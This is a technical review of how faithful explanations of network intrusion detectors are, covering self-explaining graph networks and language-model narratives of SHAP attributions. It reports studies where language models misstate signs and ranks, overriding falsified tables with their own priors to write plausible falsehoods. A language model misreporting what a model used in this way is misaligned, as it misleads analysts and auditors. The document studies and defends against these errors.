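Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, compared the explanations of four self-explainable graph neural networks with random subgraphs of the same size, using molecules and artificial test graphs. In many cases the random subgraphs did about as well or better. One model classified every graph in an artificial dataset correctly, but deleting the subgraph it gave as its explanation changed only 1 per cent of its predictions, compared with 50 per cent for a random subgraph.

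Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, explain how the two-part design can fail. Their example uses graphs with red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have nothing to do with the task. The two parts can nevertheless settle on a code:

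- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "more blue" if it receives the violet node, and "not more blue" if it receives the green one.

The model is always right, and its explanation never includes a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several published designs can reach the best possible accuracy this way. They also deliberately trained three kinds of model to give irrelevant explanations, and accuracy hardly suffered. Such codes also appeared in ordinary training that strongly favoured small subgraphs. Some models selected the green and violet nodes, and others selected background pixels in images of digits or punctuation in film reviews. However, one film-review model consistently selected emotional words.

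Common tests often failed to reject the planted explanations. A test that keeps only the selected nodes rejected 8 to 93 per cent of these explanations, depending on the model and dataset. Azzolin and colleagues propose restoring various other parts of the graph alongside the selected nodes and checking whether the decision changes. Their test rejected 48 to 100 per cent, though it may also reject some faithful explanations, because a partly restored graph can be unlike anything in the training data.

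A text can repeat a graph model's own explanation perfectly and still mislead. Suppose a detector classifies graphs of an office network that always include a gateway and a name server, the machine that answers DNS queries. The detector's extractor, which selects the nodes that serve as the explanation, could learn to select the name server for attacks and the gateway for normal traffic. A language model given the name server as the explanation will easily produce a reason, such as stolen data hidden in DNS queries, and the analyst will investigate the wrong machine. Before the language model writes anything, a program can look for nodes that are present and unchanged in every graph. An explanation that consists only of such nodes should go to an engineer instead of a language model, because these nodes alone cannot distinguish attacks from normal traffic.

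### Graphs from communication networks

The results for GraphNarrator and GSPELL come from data on citations, books, products, encyclopaedia articles and political statements. The studies of self-explaining models used molecules, artificial graphs, images and sentences. None of these results comes from a communication network.

The detector in *XG-NID* builds a separate graph for each network flow, with one node for the flow and one for each of up to 20 packets. Links connect the flow to its packets and each packet to the next. An attribution method called integrated gradients then scores the features. It moves the input gradually from a reference, usually all zeros, to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature.

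The language model, Llama 3, receives the predicted attack and the names and values of the highest-scoring features. The prompt omits the scores and the links, so the text cannot identify the order or timing of the packets as a reason for the prediction, even if it was one. For attacks that depend on packet contents, such as web attacks, Llama 3 receives a second prompt with the contents of the most important packets and instructions to classify them as malicious or normal and explain why. Llama 3 generates this answer from its own reading of the packets, and the answer may differ from the detector's reason. A program joins both answers into one explanation.

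The system gets information about other flows as running counts, such as the number of packets a machine has recently received. One sample prompt lists 7,000 ICMP packets (the type used by "ping") that reached the destination within a few milliseconds. A language model can easily describe such a count, but the count is a feature of one node, so the system does not have to explain links between machines.

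Explanations of those links are generally highlighted subgraphs. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) cites several explanation methods for security work, including one that adapts GNNExplainer to records of how programs and files on a computer affect each other. An operator could give such a subgraph to a language model to describe, but the methods tested on citation and product graphs may not transfer well.

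One obstacle to explaining decisions about computer networks is that a machine may have only an address and some counts, whereas papers and products come with descriptions that a language model can use. A machine's neighbours also may not resemble it. Papers tend to cite papers on the same topic, so "its neighbours are about reinforcement learning too" is usually a sensible reason for classifying a paper. But an attacked server's neighbours are mostly harmless clients, and an attacker's neighbours may all be victims.

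Large graphs are also a problem. GSPELL took roughly 30 to 80 seconds per node, and it splits large neighbourhoods into batches, so the language model never processes the whole neighbourhood at once. In a scan or a flood, each neighbour may look normal on its own, and a list of yes-or-no verdicts doesn't show how many neighbours behave the same way. A program should therefore count the links, group neighbours that behave alike and pass the totals to the language model, so that the text can report, for example, that one client made 5,000 short connections to the same server.

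## Checking the text against the attribution

A language model can misreport numbers even when it is given the right ones. Experts can check 40 texts about lightpaths, but not thousands of alert explanations a day. A program can check these against the attribution table, but only after a second language model turns each explanation back into a table.

### From text back to table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, introduced this check. In their set-up, a language model receives the four features with the largest SHAP values and writes a narrative of about ten sentences. Another language model, the extractor, then receives the narrative and a list of all the input features, but not the SHAP values, so it cannot copy the right answers. For each feature in the narrative, it returns up to three entries:

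- the rank, meaning how important the narrative makes the feature compared with the others
- the sign, meaning whether the narrative presents the feature as raising or lowering the output
- the value, if the narrative gives an exact number for the feature

An ordinary program compares these entries with the original table and computes an accuracy for ranks, signs and values separately:

accuracy = correct entries / (features mentioned − omitted entries)

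The three-feature detector from the first section can serve as an example. Its attribution is 0.50 for many small packets, 0.30 for long duration and 0 for port 80. Suppose the flow had 17 small packets and lasted 300 seconds, and a language model writes:

> The alarm is mainly due to the 30-second duration and, to a lesser extent, the many small packets. The use of port 80 lowered the score.

| Feature | Rank in text | Correct rank | Sign in text | Correct sign | Value in text | Correct value |
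|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 | 2 | + | + | 30 | 300 |
| Small packets | 2 | 1 | + | + | omitted | 17 |
| Port | 3 | 3 | − | no effect | 80 | 80 |

The rank accuracy is 1/3 and the sign accuracy is 2/3. The value accuracy is 1/2, because the calculation excludes the omitted packet count. The published check allows only plus and minus as signs, so a version for alerts would need "no effect" as a third option.

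Rank accuracy seems strict for a sentence with a single ranking mistake. Swapping two features puts both in the wrong place, so the formula counts two errors. A less strict measure is the share of feature pairs that are in the right order. The sentence's three features form three pairs, two of them in the right order, so it scores 2/3. The difference between the measures can be larger with four features. If a text moves the least important feature to the front, all four ranks are wrong, but three of the six pairs are still in the right order.

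He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count omitted values as correct, which would raise the example's value accuracy from 1/2 to 2/3. Under their rule, a narrative without any numbers would score 100 per cent, whereas the 2024 formula would require dividing by zero. Value accuracies from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

The 2024 formula also doesn't penalise a text for leaving out a whole feature. A text that named only the small packets could get full marks while omitting 0.30 of the 0.80 total attribution. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, adds a measure of this called SHAP-mass coverage, which is the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features in the text. For the text about small packets, that share would be 0.50/0.80, or about 63 per cent. *NEURON*'s clinical narratives reached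 94 per cent.

### How far to trust the extractor

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the check on three tabular datasets. The decision models, all random forests, predicted whether a football team would win a man-of-the-match award, whether a borrower was a good credit risk and whether a student would pass. They used GPT-4o as the extractor.

The researchers tested whether the check missed errors by shuffling the SHAP values among the four features before a language model wrote the narratives. The check found a wrong rank or sign in all 60 texts. They then tested for false alarms on 60 narratives that team members had written by hand. The check flagged eight, and the researchers found real mistakes or ambiguous wording in seven of them. Assuming the 52 unflagged texts were right, the check wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct texts.

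These results are good, but the test for missed errors was easy. Shuffling four values usually produces several mistakes, and the check only had to find one. It might do worse on a text with a single reversed sign. Even for texts with several mistakes, a perfect result on 60 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5 per cent.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then scored 60 narratives from each of four language models. The models got 96 to almost 100 per cent of the signs right, about as many as the human writers. They made more mistakes with ranks, and the weakest, Llama 3, got about 82 per cent of them right. When the researchers removed most of the prompt's instructions, including the one to emphasise each feature's rank and sign, Llama 3's rank accuracy fell to 64 per cent.

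### Tables that contradict common sense

In the most important experiment, the researchers deliberately falsified the tables. They reversed the signs and the order of the four features but left the feature values unchanged. A table might then show that scoring goals had lowered a team's chance of the award. A language model that followed the altered table would get nearly every sign wrong relative to the original. Given the usual error rate, about 4 per cent of the signs should have matched the original by accident.

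| Language model | Original signs restored (range over four runs) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 15–18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24–27% |
| GPT-4o | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31% |

The models almost never restored the original order, with at most 6 per cent of ranks matching. This fits the suggestion by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues that a language model relies on its own knowledge when a prompt contradicts it. General knowledge is enough to infer that goals help a team, but not to judge whether they matter more than possession. In the student data, the models most often restored the sign for the number of classes a student had failed, where the reversed sign was probably the hardest to justify.

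The extractor is also a language model, so it may have misread some odd but accurate sentences in the same direction. But He and Martens inspected the faulty texts themselves and saw the same behaviour in the writing. In one of their tables, a lack of family support counted towards passing, but the language model described it as a disadvantage.

Checking the text against the attribution matters when a detector has learned something odd. Suppose a company's monitoring tool caused thousands of harmless failed logins in the training traffic. A detector trained on this traffic could learn that failed logins lower the score. When someone later tries to guess passwords, the detector raises an alarm only because of the large number of packets. The attribution for failed logins is negative, but the language model writes that they made the flow more suspicious. An auditor who reads a thousand such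 texts will wrongly conclude that failed logins raise the score. An attacker who guesses more slowly, sending fewer packets at a time, may get through.

A high average sign accuracy gives little reassurance here, because the errors are most likely to affect the features an auditor needs to know about. These errors can be found by comparing the signs in the text with the table, but looser measures hardly detect them. In the experiment, reversing the tables lowered the similarity between the models' texts and the human-written ones by only about 0.01, from 0.92 or 0.93 for normal texts.

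The reasons that a language model adds are harder to check, since the table contains none. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 sensible reasons to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently for the reasons that language models wrote to justify reversed tables, and for two of the four models it fell. The models could apparently write a believable reason for either direction. Perplexity was also uninformative for He and Martens, who stopped using it.

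### Sending the text back for repair

He and Martens used the check to correct the text. The extractor reads the text, a program lists the mistakes, and a language model revises the text with this list and the original table in its prompt. The cycle stops when the program finds no mistakes or after two revisions.

The study used 100 predictions from five datasets: the earlier three plus one each on diabetes and strokes. An older DeepSeek model wrote four batches of narratives, and the researchers started from the worst batch to leave room for improvement. Its average accuracy was 90 per cent for ranks, 96 for signs and 99 for values, yet 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error. Many narratives can be faulty even when average accuracy is high, because each has 12 entries that can be wrong.

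In the simplest design, the program names the feature and the type of error but not the correct entry. Two other designs add a critic, which also explains how to fix the error. A program writes the critic's instructions, and in one version a language model summarises them. Two further designs combine the critic with a coherence agent, a language model that suggests changes to make the text flow better. Each design ran with five language models in turn, and the same model filled every role. The table shows how many of the 100 texts still failed the check after two revisions.

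| Language model | Error named only | Correction from a program | Correction and coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest design, the number fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Claude and GPT-5 could evidently find the right entry in the table themselves, but the other three models did better when the program gave them the correction. Having a language model summarise the corrections made little difference overall, so an operator can skip that step.

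The coherence agent undid much of the repair. With Claude, rank accuracy ended below its starting point on three of the five datasets in one version and on four in the other. In one credit explanation, the agent asked to move a sentence about other instalment plans, which counted against the applicant, after all the favourable factors. The new order may read better, but readers and extractors both take the order of features as a sign of importance. In these two designs, the loop also kept revising texts that had already passed, which gave the model more chances to introduce errors. It would be safer to polish the style first and run the check last.

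The table probably overstates the repair's reliability, because the same extractor guides the repair and scores the result. An error it misses is neither reported to the writer nor included in the final count. He and Martens inspected the texts that the check still rejected but not the ones it passed. They relied on the earlier result of 60 out of 60, which came from a different extractor and more obviously faulty texts.

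The extractors also reject some correct texts. On the same 100 starting texts, average rank accuracy ranged from 86 to 91 per cent depending on the extracting model. Many of these disagreements came from words such as "slightly" and "minor", which do not show which of two features matters more. In a longer run with up to nine revisions, most models stopped improving after about two. Claude still had eight rejected texts at the end, but the researchers judged that six were arguably correct and that the extractor had misread them.

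A majority vote among five extractors helped in most cases, and with the simplest design it reduced Claude's rejected texts from three to one. It did not help with the vaguest texts. The vote was wrong in 18 cases, and in four of them none of the five extractors had read the text correctly. The five extractors also still did both the steering and the scoring.

Explanations are easier to get right when they cover fewer features. When the narratives covered eight features instead of four, rank accuracy before revision, with Claude as the reader, fell from about 90 to 75 per cent. GPT-5 reached only 83 per cent after two revisions, even with corrections from a program.

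### Whether some groups get worse explanations

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) examined whether such errors affect some social groups more than others. The study used 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models explained each decision from its three most important features. The extractor came from a different company than any of the five models, and 94 of 100 extractions checked by hand were completely correct.

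| Language model | Signs correct | Ranks correct | Values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the explanation presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in the promotion model. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

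More women than men had this amount of experience, so more women received the wrong explanation. GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature in 37 per cent of the texts for women and 70 per cent of those for men. Younger employees had a similar disadvantage, and presenting them as older barely changed the accuracy, from 34 to 32 per cent. The label itself was thus not the cause of such gaps, and hiding group membership from the language model would not have solved the problem. The study found 19 significant differences in accuracy between groups or between versions of the prompt. None occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made the fewest errors.

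An alert is also an unfavourable decision, so the text can present a feature that lowered the score as a reason for suspicion. This is most likely when the alarm threshold is low. In the student data, the researchers set the threshold at a 10 per cent risk of failing to get enough cases. In a third of these cases, the three most important features all counted towards passing, and both Mistral models invented weaknesses. A security team that lowers its threshold to miss fewer attacks may get similar alerts.

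On a company network, the affected groups could be sites, shifts or types of device. If a detector learns that night-time connections are usually harmless but the language model describes them as suspicious, nearly all the wrong reasons will concern the night shift. An operator should therefore compare accuracy across such groups as well as overall. This comparison is especially important for operators who run a small model on their own hardware to keep traffic data private, since the smallest models made the most errors.

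### Applying the check to alerts

None of these three studies used network data, and all come from the same research group in Antwerp. They cover topics on which a language model has strong priors. Its priors may be weaker for the initial window size of a connection than for failed exams, so on network data it might restore fewer signs but misread more fields.

*ExAI5G* (2026), which presents a detector of attacks on 5G networks, comes closer to checking the text against the attribution. It scored several language models on criteria including whether their explanations matched the signs (positive or negative) of the attribution. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.91, but this is a rough estimate because there were only 20 test cases.

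A check of signs can miss a wrong interpretation, as the paper's example of a high-quality explanation, from the model Phi-4, shows. The explanation gives the correct sign for the field tcp.stream, attributing an alarm partly to its "large" value of 598,269, and the paper credits it with pointing to a "high volume of simultaneous connections". The field's name comes from Wireshark, a program for recording traffic, which numbers the connections in each recording in order. A large number means that many connections came earlier, not that many were open at once.

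A check for alerts needs stricter rules than the published versions. It could work like this:

1. A program selects the three or four most important fields and stores their ranks, signs, values and units.
2. A language model writes the text from this table, with fixed definitions of the fields. The prompt tells it to rank them in clear words, such as "the second most important reason".
3. An extractor from a different provider receives the text and the definitions of all the detector's fields. It returns each field's rank, sign, value and unit.
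4. A program converts the units and compares every entry with the table. It accepts either order for fields that are practically tied.
5. If anything is wrong, the program sends back the correct entries, and the language model revises the text. After two failed revisions, the program discards the text and fills in a template instead.

The unit matters because the published extractors return numbers without units, so "300 minutes" would pass as a correct report of 300 seconds. Houssel and colleagues give the example of a language model that reports throughput in bytes per second instead of bits per second, an eightfold error. The program should also reject a text that leaves out a selected feature or includes one that is not in the table. The 2024 formula skips invented features, so it does not penalize them. If the text mentions interactions, the extractor needs an additional entry for each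 pair of features, because rank, sign and value each describe a single feature.

For the faulty sentence about the three-feature detector, the program would send back this correction:

> Many small packets rank first and long duration second. The duration was 300 seconds. Port 80 had no effect on the score.

If the revised text still failed, the analyst would get the template text from the second section.

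Strict rules are sensible because a template replaces any text that fails. If the extractor wrongly rejects a good text, the analyst only gets a less fluent one, whereas a missed error gives the analyst a wrong reason. If 3 per cent of texts failed, a centre with 10,000 alerts a day would show 300 templates a day. A text that passes at once takes two calls to a language model, and one that needs two revisions takes six.

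Like the automatic judge of the optical texts, the extractor needs to be tested on deliberate mistakes before an operator relies on it. Template texts suit this test because their contents match the table. A program can plant one error in each, including wrong units, and count how many the extractor finds. Templates are easier for the extractor to read than free text, so a person should also check a sample of the language model's texts that passed.

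The program should log every error it finds, even those it repairs. If a language model keeps reversing the sign of the same field, that field probably influences the detector in a way that contradicts common sense. An engineer should examine it, because the detector may have learned something false, such as that failed logins are harmless. The attribution could also be wrong about the detector, and comparing the text with the table cannot reveal that.

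## When the text matches the attribution but misdescribes the model

A text can pass every check in the previous section and still make a false claim about the detector. The three-feature detector gives a flow with many small packets and a long duration a score of 0.90, well above its alarm limit of 0.50. The attribution assigns 0.50 to the small packets and 0.30 to the duration. Since 0.90 minus 0.30 is 0.60, a language model could easily write:

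> Long duration contributed 0.30 to the score. Without the long duration, the flow would still have been flagged.

The first sentence matches the table, but the second is false. If the same flow had a short duration, the detector would compute 0.40 and raise no alarm. An engineer who suspects a faulty duration field, like the one in the 72-minute web request, would conclude from this text that the detector would have raised the alarm even with the correct duration.

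### Why subtracting an attribution fails

The 0.30 for duration includes only half of the interaction, but taking away the long duration removes all of it.

| Part of the score | With long duration | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main effect of many small packets | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Main effect of long duration | 0.10 | 0 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.40 |

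A text based on these parts can get both the contributions and the consequence right:

> The score is 0.90. Many small packets add 0.30 on their own, and a long duration adds 0.10. The combination adds a further 0.40. If either were absent, the score would be below the alarm limit of 0.50.

Nobody could have found the mistake from the SHAP values alone, because a second invented detector, which computes 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.30B, gives the same flow the same score and the same attribution. This detector has no interaction, so its score would be 0.60 without the long duration, which makes the language model's sentence true of this detector but not of the first.

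Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their result covers attribution methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. First, the values add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the reference data. Second, if the features do not interact, each one gets the value it would get by itself. For models as flexible as neural networks, using such values to answer questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output is generally no better than random guessing.

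The theorem is about the worst case, so an attribution may be a good guide to a particular detector. But a user cannot tell whether it is without knowing more about the detector. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by running the model on changed inputs.

A feature can have an attribution of zero and still affect the score. Suppose a detector uses only duration and gives a score of 0.2 below 100 seconds, 0.8 above 400 seconds and 0.5 in between. If half the reference flows last less than 100 seconds and half last more than 400, their average score is 0.5. A flow of 300 seconds also scores 0.5, so its duration gets an attribution of zero, although the detector uses nothing else. A text should therefore use "did not move the score away from the reference" for duration and keep "had no effect" for features that the program has tested.

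Interaction values reduce these errors, but they cover only pairs. A detector might add 0.80 when three features occur together and nothing otherwise. SHAP interaction values would then give each pair 0.40 in total and each feature a main effect of about −0.13. A text based on these values would state that each feature alone lowers the score, which is false. An unexpected sign in a main effect, such as the one for fibre spans in the optical example, is therefore a reason to test the model but does not prove that the model is at fault.

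Some quality measures cannot detect any of this. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Machine Learning Explainability* (Vassiliades, Polatidis and colleagues, 2025) measures "SHAP fidelity" as the squared difference between the model's output and the sum of the reference score and the attributions. Exact SHAP values make this difference zero for every model, which is a perfect result. An attribution that gave the full 0.80 to port 80, which the three-feature detector ignores, would also get a perfect result.

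### The choice of reference traffic

An operator can reasonably choose between several references. A site that runs long backups might compare a flow with long connections, and a site with many small sensors might compare it with short exchanges of small packets. The table shows the attributions that different references produce for the same flow and the same three-feature detector.

| Reference flow | Reference score | Many small packets | Long duration |
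|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Long duration only | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Many small packets only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three rows are correct. But a text that omits the reference could name either feature as the only reason for the alarm.

How much the choice of reference matters depends on the model and the data. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) reports that explanations of random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks were more sensitive to the reference than those of logistic regression or single decision trees. It also found no obvious reference point for fraud. *RelShap* (2026), which proposes a variant of SHAP, describes the choice as negligible as long as the reference data resemble the training data. The two may differ when a company buys a detector trained on other networks and uses its own traffic as the reference.

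Some references don't describe real traffic. Programs often store the protocol as a group of yes-or-no fields, one per protocol, so a reference of all zeros is a flow with no protocol. A reference based on normal traffic is easier to interpret, and an operator can limit it to traffic from similar circumstances. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), for example, compares each anomaly with records from similar circumstances.

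The text should state the reference traffic, the period it covers and its average score. For the backup site, it could begin: "This flow scores 0.70 higher than the average of 0.20 for normal traffic at this site in September."

### Features that rise and fall together

Byte and packet counts rise together because every packet has a minimum size. Attribution methods often ignore such links when they replace some values and keep others. The sample web request sent 11 packets with 1,247 bytes to the server. If SHAP keeps the packet count but takes the byte count from a 70-byte DNS query, the detector scores a flow whose packets average about 6 bytes, although an internet packet's header alone takes at least 20. The training data contained no such flow, but the detector's score for it still affects the explanation of the real request.

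El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, call this problem domain blindness. They wrote rules for valid records, for example that the largest packet must be at least as long as the average one and that only TCP flows can have TCP flags. They prove that two models that agree on all valid records get the same attribution if the attribution method queries only those records. If the method also queries invalid records, the attributions could differ.

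The researchers then changed four attribution methods to respect the rules more closely. They compared the old and new versions of LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset. They scored each version by how well its attributions matched the change in output when they replaced the top-ranked features with average values. The score changed sign in 5 of the 12 combinations. But the new version also chose its samples differently, so the rules may explain only part of the change. El-Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet measured how often the standard methods query impossible records.

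Linked features also make it unclear how to divide the credit for a score. Suppose a detector uses only the byte count, which accounts for 0.40 of the score, and the packet count is always exactly proportional to the byte count. If the attribution method replaces the two values independently, bytes get 0.40 and packets get 0. If it keeps combinations realistic, each feature gets 0.20, because the byte count can be worked out from the packet count. An engineer who wants to know which field the detector uses needs the method that replaces values independently, even though it relies on flows that could not occur.

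Reporting linked features as a group can avoid much of the confusion, as in "The size of the flow, measured in bytes and packets, contributed 0.40." The text should also state that the attribution cannot reliably separate the contributions of bytes and packets. The record behind the text should state how the method filled in missing values.

### Estimates that change from run to run

According to *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), the SHAP software's documentation suggests using 100 random reference records, but values and rankings fluctuate when the sample is small. Larger samples take more time, which *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) lists as a drawback of one version of SHAP in detecting network anomalies. The fraud study found that 600 records gave one of the best compromises.

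LIME's explanations can also vary by chance, because it generates its similar cases at random. El-Mahmoud and colleagues repeated explanations and measured the overlap between the lists of top features, where 1 means identical lists. Standard LIME scored 1 in six of the 12 combinations. In the same six, the version with more realistic samples averaged 0.575. If each list had five features, two runs would typically have shared three or four.

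A repeatable explanation can still be wrong, because a method can make the same error every time. In *Extending XReason* (2025), two runs of SHAP on the same flows from CICIDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset, gave identical results. But its feature rankings hardly matched those of a formal method that searches for the smallest set of features responsible for a prediction. The average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The paper treats the formal method as the correct answer. SHAP and the formal method measure different things, though, so part of the gap may not be an error.

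SHAP and LIME also disagree with each other. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.137 between them for the same neural network on an older dataset, NSL-KDD. So an analyst could get a different main reason for an alert depending on which of the two the operator installed.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports the opposite. The two methods agreed on the top three features in 91.4 per cent of 500 cases, and most of the disagreements involved two features with nearly equal values. But the paper states that its SHAP software could not explain the model in question, so it is unclear whether both methods explained the same model.

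A text should give the range over several runs, such as "about 0.30, between 0.26 and 0.33 in ten runs", and mention when a second method produces a different main reason. Repeating every explanation may be impractical. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, so ten runs for each of 10,000 daily alerts would take 47 hours on one machine. An operator could repeat only the explanations that analysts open. The repeats would show random variation but would not reveal a badly chosen reference.

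### What the fidelity of a surrogate measures

Researchers usually measure the fidelity of a surrogate tree on a sample of records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this from full equivalence, where the tree and the original model agree on every possible input. Full equivalence, unlike agreement on a sample, guarantees that the tree's answers about changed flows are also true of the original model.

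The surrogate tree in the first section, which tested for port 80 instead of a long duration, matched every alarm in its data. But on a long connection to port 443 with many small packets, the detector would raise an alarm and the tree would not. Comparing attributions as well as outputs can expose such a mismatch, because the port would get credit in the tree but not in the detector. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes this comparison as internal fidelity. Its reliability depends on how accurate the attributions are.

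Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, report a fidelity above 99 per cent for a system that looks for unknown attacks. In the first stage, 100 detectors trained only on normal traffic vote on each flow. A random forest then refines the result. The researchers fitted a decision tree to the forest's outputs on two datasets, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD, and measured fidelity as how often the tree and the forest agreed. The figure therefore does not measure the 100 detectors' behaviour, and a text based on the tree cannot explain their votes.

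An overall fidelity figure also doesn't show where the tree and the model disagree. About 80 per cent of the flows in CICIDS2017 are normal, so a tree that always answered "normal" would agree with an accurate detector about 80 per cent of the time. Rare attacks hardly affect this figure. The forest learned from only eight infiltration flows and one SQL injection (an attack on a database), and a tree could get every attack of these types wrong and still exceed 99 per cent agreement. A text should state which part of the system the tree describes and give the fidelity for the type of attack in question.

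*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found a related problem with simple surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched the network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. Several predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

UNAD+ also uses LIME to explain individual flows. For attacks, LIME repeatedly highlighted the initial window size in the direction back to the client, and Alzubi and Stahl take this and similar features as evidence that the forest relies on meaningful signs of abnormal traffic. The netUnicorn paper treats reliance on the same field as a shortcut in its own data. The UNAD+ forest may not have learned that shortcut, but the LIME explanation can't show whether it did. A test on traffic from another network would give better evidence.

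### Imperfect explanations can still find faults

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation can point an engineer to a fault even if it doesn't divide the credit among features correctly. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explanations in computer security, demonstrates this with a detector trained on CTU-13, a dataset of more than 66 million flow records, including botnet traffic. Port numbers featured prominently in the explanations. The virtual machines in the dataset had used only a few port numbers, so those numbers had become a sign of malicious traffic. A separate decision tree with nine nodes showed the same pattern.

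Jacobs and colleagues found similar faults when they applied surrogate trees to published models whose results they could fully reproduce. The faults included shortcuts, accidental correlations and a likelihood of failing on unfamiliar traffic. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a modern dataset of traffic from connected devices still contains artefacts tied to addresses and timestamps.

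In the netUnicorn study, SHAP and LIME pointed to the time to live, as the surrogate tree did. *In Search of netUnicorn* nevertheless calls such observations necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model has learned a shortcut. The same standard seems right for a text. An engineer can test a suspicious feature that the text names by changing it and running the detector again, but learns little from a text that names none, because an important feature can have an attribution of zero.

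El-Mahmoud and colleagues give the defenders some further support. They used attributions to rank the inputs of a neural network and retrained several classifiers on the highest-ranked ones. With one method, they could remove 90.5 per cent of the inputs while a common accuracy score fell by a median of only 0.89 percentage points. The rankings therefore contain useful information about the traffic. But a retrained classifier can do well with features that the original network ignored, so the result is weaker evidence about what the original network used.

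The defence also depends on nobody having tampered with the explanation. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, warn that attackers can manipulate methods such as SHAP and LIME to hide malicious behaviour behind misleading explanations. A text that accurately reports a manipulated attribution would pass any comparison with the table. Operators should therefore protect the explanation software as carefully as the detector, and should never dismiss an alert just because the stated reason sounds innocent.

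### Association with the output, not cause or intent

The limits of an attribution matter most when a text is used as evidence. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a system whose explanations investigators could use in court. They require forensic reports to state clearly that SHAP values show a statistical relationship between features and the model's output, but do not show what caused the traffic and cannot prove malicious intent. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) sets a similar limit for both SHAP and LIME.

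Vela and Pellicer favour SHAP partly because it can compute exact values for their type of model. Exact values do not vary between runs, but the values for the three-feature detector are also exact, and they still led to the false sentence about duration.

The paper's own sample report sentence shows how hard the rule is to follow. It describes long transfers of large volumes, persistent connections and uneven packet sizes, and calls them a "statistical anomaly consistent with exfiltrating behavior", meaning data theft. But the fields it cites do not support that description. The field cited for large volumes measures bytes per second, which can be high for a tiny transfer that lasts a few milliseconds, and the field cited for packet sizes counts packets. The model only separates attacks from normal traffic, so it never identified data theft.

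The sentence also leaves out a feature that counted against an attack, the average length of packets sent by the client, and does not mention the model at all. A reader could take it for an expert's direct observation of the traffic. A version that follows the rule could read:

> The detector classified this flow as an attack. Compared with the reference traffic, its duration and bytes per second raised the attack score most, while the client's average packet length lowered it. These contributions describe the detector's output and do not show why the traffic occurred or what the sender intended. The detector does not distinguish data theft from other attacks.

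An investigator who suspects data theft would then know to look for other evidence, such as server logs that record which files left the network.

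## Testing the text by changing the input

Running the detector again can show whether it would still have flagged a flow if the duration had been shorter, which an attribution table cannot show. A program changes the flow record in the way the text implies, submits the changed record and compares the two decisions. This works even with a closed product, as long as the operator can submit records to it.

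### Three tests on the constructed detector

The program first needs a list of the features that the text gives as reasons. The extractor used to check the text against the attribution can produce this list.

| Test | What the program does | The text passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keeps the cited features and gives all others their reference values | The decision stays the same |
| Necessity | Gives the cited features their reference values and keeps all others | The decision changes |
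| Counterfactual | Makes the one change that the text describes | The detector gives the result that the text predicts |
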